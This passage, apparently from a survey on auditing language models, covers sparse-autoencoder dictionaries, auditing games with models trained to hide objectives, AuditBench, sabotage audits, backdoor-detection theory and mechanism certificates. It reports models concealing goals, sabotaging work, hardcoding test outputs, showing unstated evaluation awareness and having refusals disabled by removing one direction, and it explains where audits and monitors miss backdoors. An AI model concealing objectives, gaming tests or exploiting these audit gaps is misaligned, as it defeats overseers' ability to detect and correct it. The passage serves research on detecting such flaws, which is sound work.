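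From this they prove that if the features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations and strengths, the list is unique in a strong sense. No other exact dictionary can use fewer active features per input, and any with fewer entries must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs. In their illustration, someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for both. That person would then need a word for "without the pavement" to describe a tree alone, so the combined word would save nothing.

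A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for every feature after the m most common. If an SAE has m latents, the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss, it approximately recovers each feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. The theorem also requires that no feature always accompanies another, although a related result allows for parent and child features. SAEs should therefore learn the list from the most common feature downwards, and larger ones should keep what smaller ones found.

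The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that depends heavily on the data, the shared proportion was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero.

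They also predicted that general features lost through splitting would return in larger dictionaries. In the smallest SAE, a latent for words beginning with "a" caught 96 per cent of those beginning with "ab". In a 2,048-latent SAE, the best such latent caught only 24 per cent, because other latents had combined "a" with particular second letters. With 131,072 latents, the figure returned to 95 per cent. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, so an overly strict sparsity limit may be the main cause of splitting. If so, a latent like "Einstein" may combine features that a larger, less sparse dictionary would separate.

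These results make it more plausible that common features belong to a stable list, but they are weaker evidence that the list is complete. About 30 per cent of the directions did not persist, and two directions that "match" at a cosine similarity of 0.7 can be 46 degrees apart. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers only on the order of √m features, or about 360 for the largest SAE, although simulated SAEs recovered many more. The researchers have yet to test the predictions on the internal layers of a language model, which an auditor would examine.

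### Training against splitting and absorption

Other researchers change the training objective. An ordinary sparsity penalty is calculated separately for each input, which is why absorption lowers it. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead propose a penalty that depends on each latent's strength over a whole batch, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared codes.

Suppose a batch contains nine texts with other kinds of deceit and one false test report. With one latent per feature, the batch strengths are √10 and 1, which sum to 4.16. With absorption, they are √9 and √2, which sum to 4.41, so the dictionary without absorption now has the lower total. The penalty also grows with the similarity between the two latents' directions, so it doesn't affect unrelated latents.

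On Gemma 2 2B, the penalty proposed by Jin and colleagues reduced the absorption rate from 19 per cent to 6.6 per cent without worsening reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must each reconstruct the activations on their own, reached 3.6 per cent but reconstructed activations slightly less well. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may suppress distinct features that point in similar directions. The absorption rates come from the first-letter task, so they do not measure how often a latent for deceit would fail.

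### A list that is good enough to detect harm

An audit for harm requires every harmful mechanism to activate at least one entry in the feature list that the auditor would recognise as a warning, but the list doesn't have to be canonical. One dictionary might have a single latent for sabotage and another might have five for different kinds, and either could be sufficient. An auditor who uses the model's own neurons as the list avoids the question of uniqueness but still has to meet this requirement.

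Because a model has no unique list of features, "No deception feature feeds into circuit X" is ambiguous until the auditor says which dictionary defines the features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to state what such claims assume. For SAEs, they list the assumptions that the dictionary recovers the model's true directions, that its features are atomic, that each has one meaning and that none is missing. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions, though they did not choose the papers at random.

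A harm audit does not need atomic features, and it can tolerate missing entries that would not have revealed harm. However, an auditor rarely knows which missing entries those are. Circuits raise a similar problem, because different circuits can account for the same behaviour.

### When several incomplete lists help

Several dictionaries together might be sufficient where one is not. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that combining the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to joining their lists of latents into one. It tests bagging, which combines separately trained SAEs, and boosting, which trains each new SAE on the error left by the previous ones. Combining SAEs improved both the usual quality measures and performance in applications.

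Repeating the same training with new seeds fills fewer gaps in a feature list than the overlap between two runs suggests. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M. If every latent in one SAE had an independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in each of the others, about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. The actual figure was about 35 per cent, because some latents appear in nearly every run and others in hardly any. Each SAE therefore contributed about 11,000 latents that none of the others had, but this count does not distinguish new concepts from new ways of dividing old ones.

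Combining dictionaries also can't reveal features that all of them miss. Suppose half of a model's harmful features are common enough for each SAE to have an independent 60 per cent chance of learning them, and the other half are too rare for any SAE to learn. One SAE would find 30 per cent of the harmful features on average, three would find 47 per cent, and no number of SAEs would find more than 50 per cent. Peng and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect SAEs to miss the same features, because SAEs trained on the same data all learn the most common features first. A high consistency score would not rule this out, since two dictionaries can match perfectly and both lack a feature for a trigger that their data never contained.

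Using several lists helps most when their gaps have different causes. A dictionary trained on security reports may include features too rare in web text to be learned from it, and a probe for deceit can detect cases that an SAE has absorbed into another latent. The auditor can test a combination of lists by planting known mechanisms in a model and counting how many the lists reveal together. This count is a more direct measure of how useful the lists are for detecting harm than how well they agree with each other.

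## What tests with deliberately hidden behaviour show

Auditors of an ordinary model can count the flaws they find but not the ones they miss. Researchers can count misses too if they deliberately train a model to have a known flaw and check whether auditors find it. They call such a model a model organism and the search for its planted flaw an auditing game.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Its objective was to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings. Developers use scores from reward models to train chatbots.

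*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained in two stages. It first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so. To win, a team had to identify the common cause of the model's behaviour rather than a single symptom such as its liking for chocolate.

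Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams won. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, add that the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed a team that had no access to the data. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of data access.

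People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Ten independent runs at 13 per cent would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, but an auditor would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

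Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could win with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know which documents to include in the SAE's training data, and a flaw may not come from any particular document.

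### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to read the hidden objective directly from the model's activations. Their tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer receives one activation vector h and writes a short description of it. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If its output is ĥ, training minimises the average of

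‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the same reconstruction error that SAEs minimise, but with a passage of text in place of the sparse code. Both modules start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the modules could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

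The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, so, like SAEs, they leave much of it unexplained. Their advantage is that they have no fixed dictionary. A verbalizer can in principle describe anything the model has words for, including concepts that an SAE cannot name because it has no latent for them. But without a dictionary, an auditor has no list to complete, only a description of one activation at a time.

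During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions referred to the other language long before the model began to write in it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate analysis of its computation supported this.

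NLAs also revealed signs of evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs at a rate of 16 per cent in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. As a check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the measured awareness generally fell.

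These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model suspected it was being tested. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA method detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed. The researchers had read only 50 tokens from each response, which was several thousand tokens long, and mostly missed the part where the model voiced its suspicion.

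### How much the sentences helped auditors

The researchers then gave NLAs to agents playing the 2025 auditing game. They trained neither the NLA nor a comparison SAE on the invented documents, although the NLA began as a copy of the model that had learned from them. Auditors of an ordinary model could also start an NLA from a copy of that model. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs identified the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without NLAs, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model's biases.

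This is an improvement on a hard task, but the result depends on several choices. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer covered individual biases but never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, searching worked well and NLAs added nothing. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rules gave too little credit for it, but it also favours tools that provide such evidence.

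With a success rate of 12 to 15 per cent, a single run that finds nothing is very weak evidence that nothing is there. If an auditor thought there was a 10 per cent chance of such a motivation before the run, that chance would fall only to about 9 per cent afterwards.

The descriptions also contain many errors. For a couplet about a man and a carrot, the NLA's description mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the text. The rate of false statements did not fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The verbalizer might infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

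The computation required also makes wide coverage difficult. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer's activations across a 100-million-token audit would take about 50 billion tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Detection rates for different flaws

The 2025 game tested one hidden objective in one model. AuditBench covers 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have each one, or 56 models in total. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was trained not to admit it by either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

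With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without examining the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on average. A method meant to steer the models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things.

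These averages conceal large differences between behaviours. In the table, an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The last four rows cover only models given the weaker training against admitting their behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | None | 60 of 64 |
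| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | Summaries of automated test conversations | 37 of 64 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | None | 17 of 64 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | Summaries of automated test conversations | 41 of 64 |
| Criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws | None | 1 of 16 |
| Criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws | SAE | 8 of 16 |
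| Criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws | Activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Generated user messages | 29 of 32 |

The behaviour in the last row most resembles a backdoor, because it depends on who the user claims to be. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. The agent succeeded when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. User messages written by a model may therefore help an auditor guess the trigger, at least if similar conversations were part of the model's training.

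Useful evidence doesn't always lead to a correct finding. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. An SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it.

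All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so it can't be used to measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a clean model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues included clean models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor read a selection of these conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

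The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, including some in which they stated an intention to sabotage. But all five models misbehaved in minor ways, and averaging scores over thousands of conversations obscured the clear cases. The human auditor found those cases by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An audit that reports only averages can therefore miss a rare mechanism even after observing it.

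Finding three saboteurs out of three is encouraging but compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29 per cent. The saboteurs also did not behave differently during testing.

### Backdoors that stay silent during the audit

A backdoor is harder to find because it may do nothing throughout the audit. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, t − 0.5), where t measures how closely the input matches the trigger. If t never exceeds 0.2 in the audit's text, the neuron outputs zero on every token. An SAE trained on that text gains nothing from a latent for the neuron, even with a larger dictionary, and an NLA has no activity from it to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model might be unable to describe its trigger even when the trigger is present.

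A neuron's weights exist whether or not it fires. Its incoming weights determine what activates it, and its outgoing weights determine what effect it has. An auditor could therefore list every neuron that didn't fire and check whether any of them would push the model towards, say, writing insecure code. But this list could be very long, and it would miss a backdoor that uses only neurons that also do ordinary work, because those neurons would have fired.

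An auditor who has an earlier, trusted version of the model can narrow the search by comparing the two, a method called model diffing. If W is a weight matrix in the earlier version and W′ is the same matrix in the later one, the change is

C = W′ − W

Any backdoor added between two versions of a model must lie in the weight changes or in how they interact with the old weights, even if it has never fired. In AuditBench, the training that planted each behaviour could change a weight matrix by a sum of at most 64 parts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another, whereas the full matrix has thousands of directions. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Julian Minder and colleagues, in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow training. This agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately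 than agents that could only prompt the model.

Model diffing is much less helpful if the earlier version already contains the flaw, or if later training has changed nearly every weight. Outside auditors may also lack the access it requires. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give these auditors before-and-after comparisons, along with probes and experiments that alter activations. They argue that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective, but acknowledge that interpretability can't yet do so by itself either.

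### The defender's game

Another approach is to wait until the trigger appears and try to recognise it then. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

The game uses functions that output yes or no. The attacker picks a function f and a source of inputs, and one input, x*, is drawn at random from that source as the trigger. Knowing the trigger, the attacker picks a second function, f*, which must differ from f on x* but can differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives, with equal probability, either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function in full and must say which pair it received.

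The defender has a chance only if the trigger is random. Otherwise the attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, choose an input on which they differ, and call either one the original.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

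To test whether an input is a trigger, the defender tries to work out how the original function f would have answered it. They sample about 1/(5ε) inputs, record the answers of the suspect function f* and train a new function on them. The sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ, so the new function is usually trained only on answers that f would also have given. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the new functions' answers to the input being tested. If the majority answer differs from that of f*, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

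With enough votes, the proof limits the defender's chance of losing to about 15dε. If d is a billion and the backdoor affects one input in a trillion, the limit is 1.5 per cent. If the backdoor affects one input in ten billion, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Rarity therefore helps a defender who reconstructs normal behaviour, although it hinders an auditor who samples inputs and waits for the mechanism to fire.

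For a backdoor that affects one input in a trillion, each vote would require training a new function on about 200 billion examples, and the learning method in the proof can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders with limited computing power. They prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method, even when the defender has the whole model and the trigger.

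Some simple models allow a defence that uses their structure and needs much less computation. A decision tree reaches its answer, called a leaf, through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a particular leaf 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, its chance of reaching any leaf at least that deep is less than one in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many questions to single them out, so the defender can flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. The defender needs no samples and no list of the tree's other mechanisms. Nobody has found an equally simple sign of a backdoor in large neural networks.

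ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses how these results apply to a model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. The voting strategy probably wouldn't work, because such a model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so the trigger would not be random. New models trained to imitate it might also develop the same problem. The impossibility result may not apply directly either, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precisely constructed backdoor. ARC also suggests that a developer's knowledge of how a model was trained might make detection feasible even in the worst case.

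### Planted flaws and ordinary ones

Flaws in most model organisms could be easier to find than flaws in ordinary models, because researchers usually train one behaviour into an otherwise finished model over a short period. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this training alters a small, interpretable part of the model's representations, whereas a flaw that develops during general training might be more diffuse.

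In AuditBench, the agent's success rate depended heavily on how the same 14 behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting the behaviour. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training, it succeeded in only 22.2 per cent. Because a change in training method more than halved the success rate, an auditor has little basis for applying either figure to a flaw that nobody planted.

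Ordinary flaws could also be easier to find, because models may not have been trained to conceal them. Sheshadri and colleagues found one when they checked their audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. A mistake in their data had taught some models to continue past the end of an answer and write the user's next message. This happened in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled, so they corrected the data and retrained the models. Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian also came from faulty training data. Both flaws produced conspicuously odd output, so these examples provide little evidence about flaws that rarely affect what a model writes.

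In the same check of transcripts, the researchers found other oddities, but they could reproduce them in less than 1 per cent of attempts. They suggest that these oddities arose by chance in sampling. That is probably right, but a mechanism with a rare and unknown trigger would produce much the same results.

### What 18 detections in 20 would mean

Suppose an auditing method finds the flaw in 18 of 20 model organisms and never flags a clean model. Its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 68 to 99 per cent. If an auditor thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a new model had such a flaw, a clean result would lower that to about 1.1 per cent. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, that figure could be between 0.1 and 3.4 per cent.

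This calculation assumes that the unknown flaw is as easy to find as the planted ones. If there is only an even chance of that, and the method would otherwise find the flaw one time in five, the overall detection rate drops to 55 per cent and the chance of a flaw after a clean result rises to 4.8 per cent. The auditor could measure the 90 per cent detection rate very precisely by running the method on hundreds more model organisms, but that would not show whether the unknown flaw resembles the planted ones.

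It also matters which two flaws the method missed. If they were the only two backdoors among the 20, the method found no backdoors, and its overall score is almost no guide to whether it can find one. The 20 models may also amount to fewer than 20 independent trials. If they were made by planting five behaviours in four ways, they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated flaws would. Auditors should therefore report results separately for each kind of flaw and each method of planting.

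A detection rate also applies to one flaw at a time, while a model may have several. If a method had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of five flaws, it would find all five only 59 per cent of the time.

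## What can be certified about a mechanism, and at what cost

A detection rate describes how a method performed on other models, so an auditor who relies on it has to argue that the next model resembles them. A certificate is a procedure whose claim about a mechanism has a fixed maximum probability of being wrong. It concerns only the model being tested, so the auditor doesn't have to argue that the model resembles others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, prove which claims an experiment can certify and the minimum number of interventions required.

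### The information distance

Suppose an auditor thinks that three attention heads carry a language model's answer when it completes "When Ana and Leo went to the park, Leo gave a ball to". The right answer is "Ana". The auditor writes a second prompt, the donor, in which Ana gives the ball and the right answer is "Leo". They then run the first prompt, but replace the three heads' outputs at the last token with those from the donor. If the model now prefers "Leo", this interchange intervention has succeeded. He et al. call a set of heads sufficient if the intervention succeeds on more than a chosen share of prompts, such as 90 per cent.

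Say the true success rate is 91.3 per cent. The claim that these heads are sufficient is true, but a mechanism with a rate of exactly 90 per cent would make it false and would produce almost the same results. A success is 0.913/0.9 = 1.014 times as likely under the true mechanism as under this rival, and a failure is 0.087/0.1 = 0.87 times as likely. Multiplying these factors after each intervention gives the odds in favour of the true mechanism. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises with each intervention by

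0.913 × ln(1.014) + 0.087 × ln(0.87) ≈ 0.001

This average gain is the information distance between the two mechanisms, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The theorem uses the distance D* to the nearest mechanism that would falsify the claim, assuming that the auditor divides the trials among the available experiments in the most informative way:

D* = max over w of { min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ) }

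Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, a labels an available experiment, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on it. Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of the experiment's outcomes under the true mechanism and under θ′.

Let α be the largest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false. He and colleagues prove that an auditor can certify a true claim exactly when D* is greater than zero. Any certificate that is sure to succeed eventually then needs, on average, at least

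log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.001, this is 3.0/0.001, or about 3,000. In effect, the auditor needs odds of 20 to 1, whose logarithm is 3.0, and gains 0.001 per intervention. An auditor with a budget of only 1,000 interventions might be lucky, but the theory limits the chance of success to about 57 per cent.

This minimum applies to every method. He and colleagues also give a method whose average cost approaches it as α gets smaller, even if the auditor knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand. If D* is zero, however, an auditor using a valid certificate with α = 0.05 can assert the claim at most 5 per cent of the time, no matter how long the experiment runs. The value of D* depends on what the auditor can observe and how the claim is defined.

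### Access to the mechanism

An auditor who can observe only behaviour may be unable to certify anything about the mechanism behind it. Work by He and colleagues demonstrates this with two small networks of noisy on–off units. In one, every unit takes input from the other three, so information travels in loops. In the other, information passes one way along a chain. The networks differ in integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness that measures how much a network loses when cut at its weakest point. It is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain.

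The two networks nevertheless behave identically when someone sets an input and reads the output two steps later. Noise reduces the correlation between input and output to about 0.155 in both networks (0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 in the looped network and 0.394 × 0.394 in the chain), so the output matches the input about 57.8 per cent of the time. D* is therefore zero for this experiment, and no number of trials can certify that the looped network has any integrated information. If the experiment also records one interior unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1.

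The networks match only at that delay, and reading the output after one step would tell them apart. But whatever delay the experimenter chooses, every looped network has a one-way counterpart that behaves identically at that delay.

Examining a system's internals doesn't help if the recordings leave out the part that matters. In one four-unit network, He and colleagues left one unit unrecorded and found that the results after one step did not depend on that unit's reliability. The same data were consistent with values of integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits, where the maximum for any four-unit network is 1.21 bits. An auditor who reads only a dictionary's latents is in a similar position if the mechanism lies in the reconstruction error.

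With two hidden units, even long recordings may reveal only the product of two numbers describing the units' reliability. For example, values of 0.4 and 0.8 give the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, but setting one hidden unit by hand and observing the result can.

### Geometry and cliffs

The size of a circuit is awkward to measure because the auditor selects sets of heads by success rate but reports the number of heads. The reported size is that of the smallest set that succeeds on more than 90 per cent of prompts. If a small change in the model raises the best three-head set from 89.9 to 90.1 per cent, the reported size may fall from four to three, a jump that He et al. call a cliff.

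The work needed to certify that three heads are sufficient depends on how far the best set's success rate exceeds the threshold. The table gives the results of their formula for a single set of heads, with a threshold of 90 per cent and α = 0.05.

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.037 | 82 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,300 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
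| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

Halving a claim's distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the work needed to certify it, so a few difficult claims can use up most of an audit's budget. He and colleagues calculated the minimum work needed to certify 1,199 true claims about versions of Pythia 160M. The 1 per cent of claims that needed the most work accounted for 54 per cent of the total.

Researchers usually measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the result if it exceeds a threshold. This method is unreliable close to a cliff. In tests on six models the size of GPT-2 small, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, the method accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the same models.

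### Different circuits behind equal accuracy

Cliffs matter more because models that perform equally well can work differently. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of Pythia 160M differing only in random seed. All ten models chose the right name at least 91 per cent of the time in sentences like the one about Ana and Leo. The smallest sufficient set had one head in two of the models, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the remaining model, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

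Circuits also changed within a single training run. From step 20,000 to the end of training, one model's accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent, while the share of prompts on which its best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. The smallest sufficient set the researchers found changed size between consecutive checkpoints twelve times.

A certificate applies to one set of weights. A developer who trains a model further can't assume that an earlier finding about its circuits still holds, even if the model's accuracy is unchanged.

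### The logic of the claim

An auditor can also waste effort by measuring more than the claim requires. To show that some set of at most three heads is sufficient, they need to find only one such set, which He and colleagues call a witness. Their "witness certificate" averages the evidence over all the candidate sets, so strong evidence for one set is enough. Another valid certificate multiplies the evidence for all the candidates, which requires estimating success rates that don't affect the claim. On the same language-model data, this second certificate needed 5 to 143 times as many interventions as the witness certificate.

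A huge number of possible sets need not greatly increase the testing needed for a certificate. The largest models tested had up to 10²⁶ possible sets. The auditor can use any search method, provided that evidence for a set counts only from the moment the search proposes it. The amount of testing then depends on how early the search proposes a good set, and hardly at all on how many sets exist.

### Audits of seven language models

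He and colleagues then audited seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital and answering a multiple-choice question. For each model and task, a search proposed small sets of heads and a pilot study estimated their success rates. Before the live audit, the researchers recorded the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted cost of each certificate. Every live intervention used a freshly drawn pair of prompts.

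Researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. All the certified sets also passed their thresholds on a separate sample. The researchers had given an 80 per cent prediction range for the number of interventions each claim would need, and 89 per cent of the actual numbers fell within their ranges. Some estimates were well off. For example, one claim took about 11,800 interventions when the median prediction was about 3,100.

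The high success rate is partly due to how they chose the claims. They registered a claim only if its best candidate had beaten the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points in the pilot, and they audited it only if they predicted that the audit would fit the budget. The search and pilot used to find the candidates took about 8 million interventions on stored activations, compared with 340,000 live interventions for the certificates.

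The same method worked for a safety mechanism. In the five models that refused harmful requests most often, He and colleagues certified that, for more than 90 per cent of such requests, removing a single direction from the activations stops the model from refusing. Each certificate took 120 to 200 live interventions. Removing the direction cut refusals from between 65 and 91 per cent of 572 harmful requests to at most 1.4 per cent. An auditor could use such a result to show that a model's refusals depend on something easy to disable.

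### The cost of showing that no smaller set is sufficient

Certifying that no smaller set of heads is sufficient takes many more interventions, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. He et al. needed about a thousand interventions to rule out all the single heads in a model. Ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions in models with 56,280 to 165,600 pairs.

The next table gives results for the multiple-choice task in Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has 336 heads. The last two rows extend the count to a hypothetical model of the same size in which no set of three or four heads is sufficient.

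| Claim | Sets to check | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of three heads is sufficient | One witness | 160 |
| No single head is sufficient | 336 | 672 |
| No pair is sufficient | 56,280 | 112,560 |
| No set of three is sufficient | 6.3 million | About 12.5 million |
| No set of four is sufficient | 522 million | About 1 billion |

Testing takes about two interventions per set because most small sets fail every time. A set with a true success rate of at least 90 per cent would fail twice in a row with probability at most 1 per cent, so two failures are enough to rule it out. The auditor does not need stricter tests when there are more sets. If the claim is false, at least one set is sufficient, and the auditor can go wrong only by ruling out that set, which has a probability of at most α however many other sets there are.

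Two interventions per set is close to the minimum, and a set whose success rate is just below the threshold could need thousands. An auditor who works with features instead of heads also has many more sets to test. Testing the 72 trillion pairs of alive latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take about 144 trillion interventions at two per pair.

Some heads may counteract others, so a large set of heads can fail even though a smaller set inside it would have succeeded. If adding heads never lowered a set's success rate, one large set that failed would rule out all the smaller sets inside it, and an auditor could skip most of this work.

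### Prompts and components outside the certificate

A certificate that no pair of heads is sufficient covers only the listed heads, one kind of intervention at the last token, and prompts drawn from a chosen source, so it does not show whether a model contains a dangerous mechanism. For the name task, that source was twelve sentence templates filled with 149 first names and a few places and objects. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in such prompts, the audit would give the same results with or without the backdoor.

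The information distance also gives a precise statement of the problem of proving a negative. Suppose an auditor wants to certify, by sampling prompts, that a mechanism never fires. The claim would be false if the mechanism fired once in a trillion prompts, or even a million times less often. Because mechanisms that would falsify the claim can be arbitrarily close to the true one, D* is zero.

The auditor can instead try to certify that the mechanism fires on less than a fraction p of prompts. If its true firing rate is zero, D* is approximately p, and certification at α = 0.05 takes about 3/p prompts, as in the rule of three.

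A certificate also limits only the chance that the claim, as the auditor defined it, is false. Lin and Liu list further assumptions behind experiments that replace activations, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the replacement does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. If the replacement did activate one, an auditor could correctly certify that exchanging the activations of three heads changes the answer, then wrongly conclude that the model normally computes its answer through those heads.

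### Proofs that cover every input

An auditor who wants a result about all inputs needs a proof instead of a sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how a model works to prove a minimum for its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough that they could also check the answer for every input.

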